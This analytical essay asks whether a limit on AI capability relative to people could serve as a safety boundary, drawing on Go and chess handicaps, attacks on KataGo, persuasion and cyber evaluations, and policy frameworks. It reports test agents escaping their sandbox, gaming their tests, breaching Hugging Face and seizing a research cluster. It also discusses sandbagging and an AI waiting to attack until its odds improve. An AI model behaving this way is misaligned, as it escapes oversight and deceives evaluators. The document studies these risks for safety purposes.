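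According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while he was thinking.

Professionals have done much worse in quicker games with the same handicap. According to an interview in Lantz's *go lives*, FineArt, another leading program, gives two stones to any professional who challenges it online and wins roughly 90% of the games, played at about a minute per move. If Shin had only had a 10% chance in each game against KataGo, he would have won at least two out of three about 3% of the time, so his real chance was probably higher. He had more time, more at stake and more skill than the average professional.

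Three games are too few to show that two stones make an even match. Shin said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with that handicap. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he had never beaten a comparably strong program in practice with two stones. The match suggests that two stones can be enough for the best human with plenty of time, but that most professionals would need more.

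KataGo may also have been a relatively easy opponent at a handicap. Shin observed that it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind, a weakness Stockfish shared. In April 2026 another Go program played seven handicap games against professionals in Seoul. Some players thought its style relied on tricks. The forum thread *Anyone else looking forward to this?* reports that professionals lost at five stones and won at four. The report is unconfirmed, and one player in the thread thought that professionals used to large handicaps would have coped easily. If the report is correct, Go programs may be able to get better at odds games, as Leela did.

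Human players have improved too. The professional player and commentator Park Jung-sang believes that Shin would have struggled even with three handicap stones if players had not spent the past ten years learning from programs. The weaker side in a conflict may also learn from the stronger if it survives long enough and can study how the stronger side acts.

There may also be a limit to how many stones any opponent could give. In *Code Name* (2026), a discussion of the April event, one player recalls a saying attributed to the 20th-century master Go Seigen. He reportedly said that against God he would be unsure of the result with two stones, quite sure of winning with three, and willing to bet his life with four. If this guess about perfect play is roughly right, the best humans would have a chance with four stones against any opponent, however skilled. In conflicts outside Go, greater skill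 may be able to overcome larger disadvantages.

### Weak players who beat a superhuman program

All these results concern people who play well by ordinary standards. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found a way to beat KataGo by playing badly, described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an adversary program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary had access to the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not to the network's internal workings. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

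The adversary loses to amateurs, yet it won over 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 possible continuations per move. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. With ten million per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then surrounding it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it loses the stones, often until just one move before. A human amateur would see the threat and avoid it.

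People can use the trap too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones, an advantage with which a professional would beat any normal opponent almost every time. The flaw therefore outweighed both KataGo's superior skill and a huge advantage in resources.

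KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by adding such positions to the program's training. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but after further training it won 47% of games against a newer KataGo examining 4,096 continuations per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was the developer's method of training on examples of the trap. The second put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo learned to defend against it. The third replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, in case the original design had caused the problem.

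| Defence | Continuations examined per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples (KataGo of December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| Training on examples (KataGo of May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker in the first row exploited a new flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The other attackers used variations on the ring. People find these variations similar and about equally easy to avoid, but training KataGo against one did not reliably protect it against the next.

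The defences did make attacks harder. Training the attackers in the first and third rows took only about 5% or 6% as much computation as training the programs they beat, but the attacker in the third row won just 4% of games when its opponent examined 4,096 continuations per move instead of 512. Learning to block a known attack also takes little computation. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work.

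The newest version of KataGo tested was more than two years old when Shin played his match, so the tests cannot show whether the version he faced still had the flaw. Shin did not need the flaw to win, since press accounts describe ordinary openings, territory and fighting in his wins.

### What this does to ratings

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no single rating can represent the adversary's strength. Its games against KataGo alone would put it about 600 Elo points above that superhuman program, while its games against people would put it below an amateur.

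A rating summarises results against past opponents, and it predicts future results only if new opponents play in roughly the same way. The estimate for the amateur against Stockfish assumes normal amateur chess, so it does not apply to someone who has found a flaw in the program. Nobody could have estimated such a player's chances against KataGo from its record before 2022 because, as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited KataGo's flaw, despite years of use by enthusiasts and professionals.

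Even when a capability gap makes ordinary resistance hopeless, someone who finds the right weakness may therefore have a good chance. But the researchers could practise on a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its defeats while they practised, and people opposing a hostile AI might lack these advantages. An AI that noticed the attack could change its behaviour or prevent people from studying it.

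The stronger side can search for weaknesses too. Leela's odds versions win partly by steering people into positions that people tend to mishandle. An AI with enough records of human behaviour might find mistakes that people make as reliably as KataGo made its own, and people, unlike KataGo, can't be retrained in a few weeks.

### What the games leave out

Chess and Go have fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, so neither can invent a new weapon, hide an army, bribe the other side's pieces or bring in an ally. titotal thinks that secrets, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side, which would make the exchange rate worse for people than it is in chess. A reader added that strategy video games often give their computer opponents far more resources than the human player, and good players still reliably beat them, overcoming a much larger shortage than one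 queen.

Other differences could help people. If they discovered an AI early, it might start with a disadvantage far greater than any handicap in chess. They could also use a weaker AI that they control, and their greater resources might let it defeat a more intelligent one. But a chess player always knows that the game has begun and commands every piece, which may not be true of people facing an AI.

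Finally, chess and Go players can learn from a loss and try again. titotal lost or drew about fifty games with an extra rook before winning one. Shin lost his first game to KataGo, and Xiong had a losing score on his first day against Leela. People might not survive their first defeat in a war that could end in extinction.

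## What contests involving language models show

Language models can compete at some activities that chess and Go leave out, such as persuading people, bargaining and attacking computer networks. Most of the experiments compare only a few models or a few kinds of opponent, but one, on a simple counting game, covers enough models to show how results change as general ability rises.

### Where more ability stops helping

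In the counting game, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write programs that play the game, then set the programs against each other. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

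Below a minimum of general ability, skill at the game stayed flat. Above the minimum it rose, and then it levelled off once the models had found the best strategy. Engels and colleagues describe this with three straight lines:

skill = s, if g ≤ g1

skill = s + α(g − g1), if g1 < g < g2

skill = s + α(g2 − g1), if g ≥ g2

Here g is general ability, s is the lowest level of skill, and α is how many points of game skill each extra point of general ability adds. General ability affects game skill only between g1 and g2.

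Skill stops rising because perfect play is possible. A player who brings the total to 16 can always win, because whatever the opponent adds, the player can then reach 21. The same reasoning applies to 11, 6 and 1, so the player who starts can always win by choosing 1. If both programs use this strategy, the one that starts wins, even if a far more capable model wrote the other.

Suppose g1 is 1,000, g2 is 1,200 and α is 2. In every row of the table, the two models are 200 points apart in general ability.

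| Weaker model's general ability | Stronger model's general ability | Gap in game skill | Weaker model's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 900 | 0 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,100 | 200 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 400 | 9% |
| 1,100 | 1,300 | 200 | 24% |
| 1,300 | 1,500 | 0 | 50% |

The same capability gap can matter a great deal or not at all, depending on where it falls on the scale. The weaker side's chance also has a floor. A model at 1,000 scores 9% against one at 1,200 and the same against one at 3,000. Where a task has a ceiling, capability beyond it gives no further advantage.

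However, the floor may be too low to help. If the range between g1 and g2 were three times as wide, the floor would be 0.1%. Within that range, α acts like the decisiveness, m, of a contest. When α is 2, a lead in general ability that would give odds of 10 to 1 gives odds of 100 to 1 in the game.

The three lines fit the weakest models less well, perhaps because votes on Chatbot Arena partly reflect which answers people like. A bigger uncertainty is where the ceiling lies in tasks that matter more than counting to 21, which Grace calls the question of headroom. In four other games, where a weaker model oversees a stronger one, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight would succeed between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time when the stronger model leads by 400 points in general ability. The highest figure comes from a game where guessing succeeds half the time.

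### Persuading people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people of increasing skill. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Participants were not told which kind of partner they had. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat.

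| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. Their scores rose by about one point, which could be due to chance.

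Hackenburg and colleagues found no good evidence that any of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the average AI. But people still won over some opponents. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 24% to 34% supported it after talking with a person, compared with 48% after talking with an AI. The AI's odds of converting an opponent were therefore roughly two to three times a human persuader's.

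The AI's lead seems to have come from its speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Whether the AI was more capable therefore depends on what one holds fixed, since it was more persuasive in the same amount of time but not with the same number of words.

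Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and it shifted opinion by about four points more at full speed. Opinion shifted roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so another four points would take about 114 claims. At the same number of words per claim, that would be nearly 6,000 words, more than most people can read in 14 minutes. The AI's advantage may therefore be limited by how much its audience can read.

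In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. They first talked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The AI was 3.2 times as effective as the canvassers at raising money, but only about 1.9 times as effective as canvassers from the same firm at changing opinions. Ratios are meaningful here because an effect of zero means no persuasion. But the canvassers' true effect on gifts could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the first ratio is very uncertain and the two ratios may not differ.

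When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The experiments involved strangers communicating by text, and the AI and the human persuaders never competed for the same person at the same time. Someone the listener already trusted might do better against an AI.

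### Bargaining between unequal models

In price negotiations, whatever one side gains the other loses. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had language models bargain as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, larger models got better deals in both roles, whether they bargained with each other or with another company's model, DeepSeek-R1.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found a similar advantage in negotiations between buyers and sellers in a supply chain. When both models came from the same family, the more capable one took a larger share in either role by holding out longer. Patience affected the division more than capability did. When the models came from different companies, their relative capability was not enough to predict which would get the better deal.

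If patience is the main advantage, standard bargaining theory suggests that the split shifts gradually as one side's advantage grows. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two sides make alternating offers, and each loses something by waiting. When offers follow each other quickly, a side that loses value half as fast as its opponent gets two thirds of the gains, and one that loses value a tenth as fast gets ten elevenths. These shares fit the ratio form with m equal to 1.

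Other experiments suggest that models make poor use of their advantages. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some models what the other side valued. The models used this information accurately in their reasoning, but it did not reliably get them better deals. Opening offers strongly influenced the final agreements. Requiring models to state what they wanted in return for each concession made individual offers look more strategic, but did not make the agreements more efficient.

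*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied each side's bargaining strength by changing its alternatives to a deal and how urgently it needed one. Sellers in a weak position still opened very high, at $235,000 for models in the GPT-4.1 series. Models also tended to concede more from strong positions than from weak ones. As a buyer, OpenAI's o4-mini made its largest concessions in a scenario where it had the advantage.

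In Fearon's theory, a side's bargaining power depends on what it can expect if talks fail. Models that respond so little to that fallback would be a poor basis for estimating how much power matters. A more capable model might get far better terms from the same position by using its leverage. These experiments therefore support the view that stronger models tend to get more, but they do not identify a ratio at which the weaker side gets nothing.

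### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built an exercise called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's computer network. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model from Anthropic, averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the exercise, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

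A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished the exercise in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. In three of ten attempts, the later version also finished a second exercise that no model had completed before. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 have since come close to completing all 32 steps on average.

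The average number of steps completed rose by just over a third, from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview. Counting only finished attacks would make this look like a sudden new ability, because Opus 4.6 finished none. In a chain of 32 independent and equally hard steps, raising the success rate at each step from 96.3% to 98.4% doubles the share of finished attacks, from three in ten to six in ten. But with only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six finished attacks could easily be luck.

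One unusually hard step could also produce a real jump, because a model that cannot do it never finishes. The results provide slight evidence of this. If every step were equally hard and each attempt ended at its first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about one attempt in five. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten, which would happen about 9% of the time under these assumptions.

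Computing power matters as well as skill. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so it would probably get further with more tokens.

The exercise had no active defenders. The simulated network also lacked common defensive software, the attacker began with access to the network, and actions that would have set off an alarm had no consequences. AISI still listed these gaps in July 2026. Because the results measure a model's performance against fixed obstacles, they can't provide a ratio between an attacker's capability and a defender's.

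Even a modest defence could considerably reduce the attacker's chance of finishing. If the network's defenders caught and expelled the attacker at one step in twenty, that chance would fall from 60% to about 12%.

The American consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on a defended network, letting each choose its own commands. Only Claude Mythos completed the intrusion, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. But the models' ranking changed once they had supporting software, so even an accurate ranking of models on their own may not predict what they can do with better tools.

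### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company that could fight back. OpenAI was testing several models' skill at cyberattacks, with weaker safeguards than its public products have, when the agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to do this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly looking for ways to pass their tests, and many of the tasks they were discussing may have been impossible.

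TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that independent investigators at METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers, took complete control of at least one, and obtained some private data and various passwords and access keys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had altered the public models or datasets, and confirmed that the software the company distributes was clean.

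The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access two days later. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to pick out suspicious activity, had detected the intrusion. Staff then used other AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own computers. It had first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing material from the attack. According to The Decoder, GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind the leading models on AISI's 32-step exercise. Reconstructing an attack from complete records is easier than carrying one out, so a weaker model may be enough for the defender.

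OpenAI took longer to find out what its own agents were doing. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI announced its involvement five days later. In the meantime, the agents had gone on to gain full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and the company began stopping the tests that day.

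Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some earlier warning signs and failed to act on others. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the team's finding was. Detection failed partly because information did not reach the right people, and comparing the agents' skill with the defenders' would not have predicted that.

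The incident tests whether people can contain a capable system that has few resources of its own. The agents had no money, computers or legal rights, and they depended on machines that OpenAI could switch off. titotal supposed that people might discover a rogue AI at this stage, and people did discover these agents, but only after the agents had broken into another company. The agents also gained resources by taking over other people's servers, and OpenAI found that they had pooled the computing power of tests meant to run separately.

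But the agents were not trying to defeat or outlast the people who stopped them. They sometimes got in each other's way, and they kept working on Hugging Face's systems for days, trying to get a higher score that they would not have received on the real test. An equally skilled system preparing for a conflict could have spent those days hiding itself or acquiring computers beyond OpenAI's control.

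## Whether a capability ratio could serve as a safety boundary for AI

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become "relative to people". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that a system far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, even if it has exactly the goals its makers intended. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman suggest no ratio. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

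### What a ratio limit would need

A limit on the capability ratio would require a single scale for measuring both an AI's capability and what people and their tools can do against it. It would also require an estimate of the ratio at which resistance becomes futile, a margin for error, and someone to enforce the limit.

A safety limit should be set far below the ratio at which human resistance becomes hopeless, so that the AI is too weak to have any real chance of taking over. The table shows both extremes, using the ratio form of the contest function and assuming that the two sides have equal resources.

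| People's chance of winning | AI's capability relative to people's, m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times | 10 times | 4.6 times |
| 50% | equal | equal | equal |
| 95% | 1/19 | 1/4.4 | 1/2.7 |
| 99% | 1/99 | 1/10 | 1/4.6 |

When m is 2, the ratios in the first and last rows differ by a factor of 100, and a limit set just below the higher ratio would protect almost nobody.

On these assumptions, people would probably lose to any AI more capable than they are. Altman and Brockman want to allow such systems, so they have to rely on the AI's goals or on people having more resources. If m is 2, an AI ten times as capable as people but with a hundredth of their resources would have only a 1% chance of winning. A capability limit therefore means little without an assumption about resources.

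The margin has to cover errors in estimating both the AI's capability and the defenders'. If tests might reveal only a third of an AI's true capability, and might make the defenders look twice as capable as they are, the limit should be at most a sixth of the estimated safe ratio. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argues against building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and proposes caps on the computing power that developers may use. Its appendix includes a larger margin in its liability rules, under which developers could escape the strictest liability by staying at least ten times below the caps.

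### The limits in use

Developers' safety frameworks mostly set absolute levels of dangerous capability. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model has High capability if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could introduce unprecedented new ones. The April 2025 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

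Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. One of the company's thresholds concerns help with making novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, according to its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and applies some safeguards before a model reaches them, which leaves a margin.

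These levels depend on the strength of defences more than they appear to. In September 2026 OpenAI gave its Astra model the first Critical rating for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Better defences could prevent this and so bring the same model back below the Critical threshold.

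Some thresholds compare AI with people directly. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) quotes Anthropic's threshold for AI research as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, an example policy for developers behind the leaders, compares models with human experts and with the best models of early 2024. But a comparison with a fixed group is still an absolute limit. A rule that allows AI to be three times as capable as a 2024 expert would permit the same systems in 2028, even if better tools had made experts five times as capable by then.

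Laws set thresholds based on computing power, which regulators can measure before a developer trains a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes the two best-known thresholds. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a former American executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26. Developers could cross either threshold, but doing so brought extra duties.

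Toh and Jain consider computing power a coarse measure, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. They would treat a model as dangerous if its training took a lot of computation, but wouldn't assume that a model trained with little is safe. Aguirre suggests that an agency could lower his cap on computation as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers demonstrate safety. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, the agency would have to cut the cap by a factor of eight over three years to keep the same limit on capability.

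Toh and Jain also want a Capability Boundary, the greatest capability and autonomy an AI could have while people keep effective control of it. They write it into their formulas as a maximum value but give no figure.

### The case for a relative limit

The danger from an AI depends partly on the defences against it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that if oversight and safeguards improve, an AI will need more capability to undermine human control. How much it needs also depends on its resources, for example on whether people have given it access to critical infrastructure. An absolute limit on capability that was right when regulators set it will become too strict if defences improve and too lax if they deteriorate.

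A relative limit could also give developers a reason to pay for better defences. Under a ratio limit, if the people defending banks, hospitals and power grids become twice as capable, an AI twice as capable as before poses the same risk. A developer that wanted to release a stronger model could therefore help those defenders improve. The limit should also fall if people rely on AI so heavily that they lose skills, although Altman's post mentions only increases.

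The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggests a similar compromise in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He argues that people's control declines as an AI's capability rises, and that they could look for an equilibrium at which they give up some capability in return for some control. Since he describes a gradual decline, the equilibrium would depend on how much risk people accept, not on a threshold.

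Aguirre's later essay *Control Inversion* gives a reason to think the gap between people and AI matters even if the AI is well-intentioned. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the speed of her fast-growing company. In a 40-hour working week, she has what feels like 48 minutes to read reports and make decisions. She could lose control of the company even if her employees were loyal. Aguirre does not propose a maximum ratio. He argues that superintelligence developed on the current course would be uncontrollable, and the essay expressly avoids recommending a policy.

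A relative limit also has to specify whether the defenders' capability includes their AI tools. Leaving the tools out would understate what people can do, but counting them could make the limit rise without end. Suppose the limit is three times the defenders' capability, and using the best AI allowed makes the defenders half as capable as that AI. Each new limit is then 1.5 times the previous one, and after six rounds the limit is about 11 times the original. The ratio stays the same, but a shrinking share of the defenders' capability comes from people, so their safety increasingly depends on whether the tools keep working for them.

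### Measuring both sides

Altman and Brockman would base the limits on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI has published its models' progress on this measure. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check the values, because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

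Perplexity is an especially poor measure for comparing AI with people. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* that even small language models predicted text better than people. Those models were much worse than people at most other tasks, so a limit on perplexity relative to people would have stopped AI development years before any danger of a takeover.

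METR's time horizon looks more promising, because hours have a true zero. It is the time a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models reached that level by spring 2026. Longer tasks would extend the scale, though they take more time and money to create. Even then, a model with a 32-hour horizon is not necessarily twice as good at defeating an opponent as one with a 16-hour horizon. Indices that combine several benchmarks have no true zero, so they cannot supply a ratio.

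People's capacity to control an AI is even harder to measure than the AI's capability. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define the capability-control gap as an AI's capability minus people's capacity to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt it. They say there may be a critical gap beyond which safeguards are inadequate, but they give no number for it because nobody has a common scale for the two quantities. Rescaling two unrelated scores to run from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable.

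They also warn that a total score can hide a weakness. Suppose the defenders are ten times as capable as an AI in three fields but only half as capable in a fourth. They are still far more capable on average, but the AI can attack through the fourth field. Separate limits for each field would address this. Toh and Jain similarly classify a system by whichever of their criteria gives the strictest result.

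Testers could avoid the problem of scales by measuring the outcome of a contest. They could have an AI attack realistic networks that people defend with their best tools, and set the limit at a maximum success rate. This would measure the risk in that contest directly and reflect any improvement in the defenses. But it takes about 300 failed attacks in a row to show with 95% confidence that an AI succeeds less than 1% of the time. And nobody can run a realistic trial of a world takeover, so someone would have to judge how results in hacking, persuasion and other fields combine.

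Absolute limits are also hard to measure. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It took until 1 September to conclude that the model had. With a relative limit, the defenders' capability would be uncertain too.

### How quickly a margin runs out

If an AI's capability doubles every four months and the defenders' capability stays the same, a tenfold margin disappears in about 13 months. Four months is roughly the recent doubling time for time horizons, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), although capability in a conflict may grow at a different rate. The margin lasts longer if the defenders improve too.

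| Defenders' capability doubles every | Time until a tenfold margin is gone |
|---|---|
| never | 13 months |
| 12 months | 20 months |
| 6 months | 40 months |
| 4 months | never |

Sienicki and Sienicki use the term "control lag" for the delay between a change in AI systems and an adequate response. If capability doubles every four months, a government that takes a year to respond needs an eightfold margin to cover the delay alone. They point out that developers can avoid the danger by postponing deployment until the safeguards are ready.

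Frequent testing would also help. At the same rate of growth, an AI's capability rises by only about 19% in a month, so a developer that tests a model every month and stops in time needs little extra margin to cover growth between tests. That margin could be too small if capability jumps between tests, or if a new tool makes a model more capable after testers have approved it.

### Systems that hide or wait

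A model could also perform badly on purpose so that testers underestimate it. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and lists it as a research area in its framework. A limit based on test results would not stop such a model.

Good behaviour is also weak evidence of safety, because a system that expects to lose a conflict can wait until its chances improve. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of succeeding now and would have a 60% chance in two years, but there is a 30% chance that its developer replaces it before then. Waiting gives it a 42% chance overall, so it waits, and for two years people see the same good behaviour they would see from a harmless AI. This is a problem for limits that rise with confidence in safety, because the good behaviour could increase people's confidence without reducing the danger.

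But waiting is risky for an AI whose developer often replaces its models. As in Saklakov's model, an AI that expects people to shut it down soon does better to act at once, while they can probably still stop it. Frequent replacement no longer protects people this way if the AI expects its successors to share its goals, because they could then act in its place.

Testers can also look for signs that a model is hiding capability. If a new model took ten times as much computation as the last one but scores no better, testers have reason to investigate. A safety margin can allow for hidden capability if people know roughly how much a model could hide.

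### Many attempts

If a limit leaves an AI with a 5% chance of taking over in each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 14 independent attempts is 51%. There could be many attempts, because several developers train powerful models and each can run thousands of copies. The table shows how weak each AI would have to be to keep the total risk at 5%.

| Attempts | Highest acceptable chance per attempt | AI's power relative to people's, m = 1 | m = 2 |
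|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1/19 | 1/4.4 |
| 14 | 0.37% | 1/272 | 1/17 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 1/1,950 | 1/44 |

The risk adds up more slowly if people learn from failed attempts. If they permanently shut down every similar system after the first failure, the total risk would never exceed 5%. If each failure had an even chance of causing such a shutdown, the total would stay below 10%, however many attempts were possible.

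The response to the incidents of 2026 was less thorough. In September, OpenAI temporarily paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, but told the news site TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any security incidents.

### Making developers stop

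A developer that stops at the limit falls behind rivals that continue past it. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI's pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that the company makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Smaller precautions also take resources. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

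Anthropic's policy shows how competition can weaken a voluntary limit. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that, under the new version released in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a voluntary framework, so the company was free to change it.

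Altman and Brockman propose a shared standard that does not put cautious developers at a disadvantage. They do not specify how anyone would enforce it or what part governments would play. Toh and Jain compare three possible authorities. Developers can classify their own systems quickly, but without independent checks. Governments can set legal limits, but only slowly and coarsely. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, that certifies systems against published criteria.

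The penalty for crossing the line also has to outweigh the gain. If crossing it is worth $10 billion to a company and inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed $20 billion. Aguirre would make developers of highly general, capable and autonomous systems liable for any harm those systems cause, even without negligence. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence. But a penalty that follows a catastrophe may come too late, or there may be nobody left to impose it, so inspectors would have to act before a developer finishes training.

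A ratio is harder to enforce than a fixed number because a developer can dispute both parts of it, arguing that its model is less capable than the tests suggest or that society's defences have improved. An agency could reduce such disputes by estimating the ratio itself and using it to set a published cap on computing power. Inspectors would then have one number to check, which the agency would update each year as algorithms and defences changed.

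### Limiting resources instead

People could also limit what an AI has to work with, such as computing power, money and access to machines. *The Loss of Control Playbook* argues that capability thresholds are intuitive but not yet practical, and recommends giving an AI system only the resources and opportunities it needs for its task. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) similarly proposes that institutions keep control over irreversible decisions, critical resources and an AI's ability to expand itself.

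Limiting what a system can do outside its task has a similar effect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of a future self-driving car that drives better than any person. The car would be intelligent and autonomous but would pose a negligible risk of escaping human control because it could only drive.

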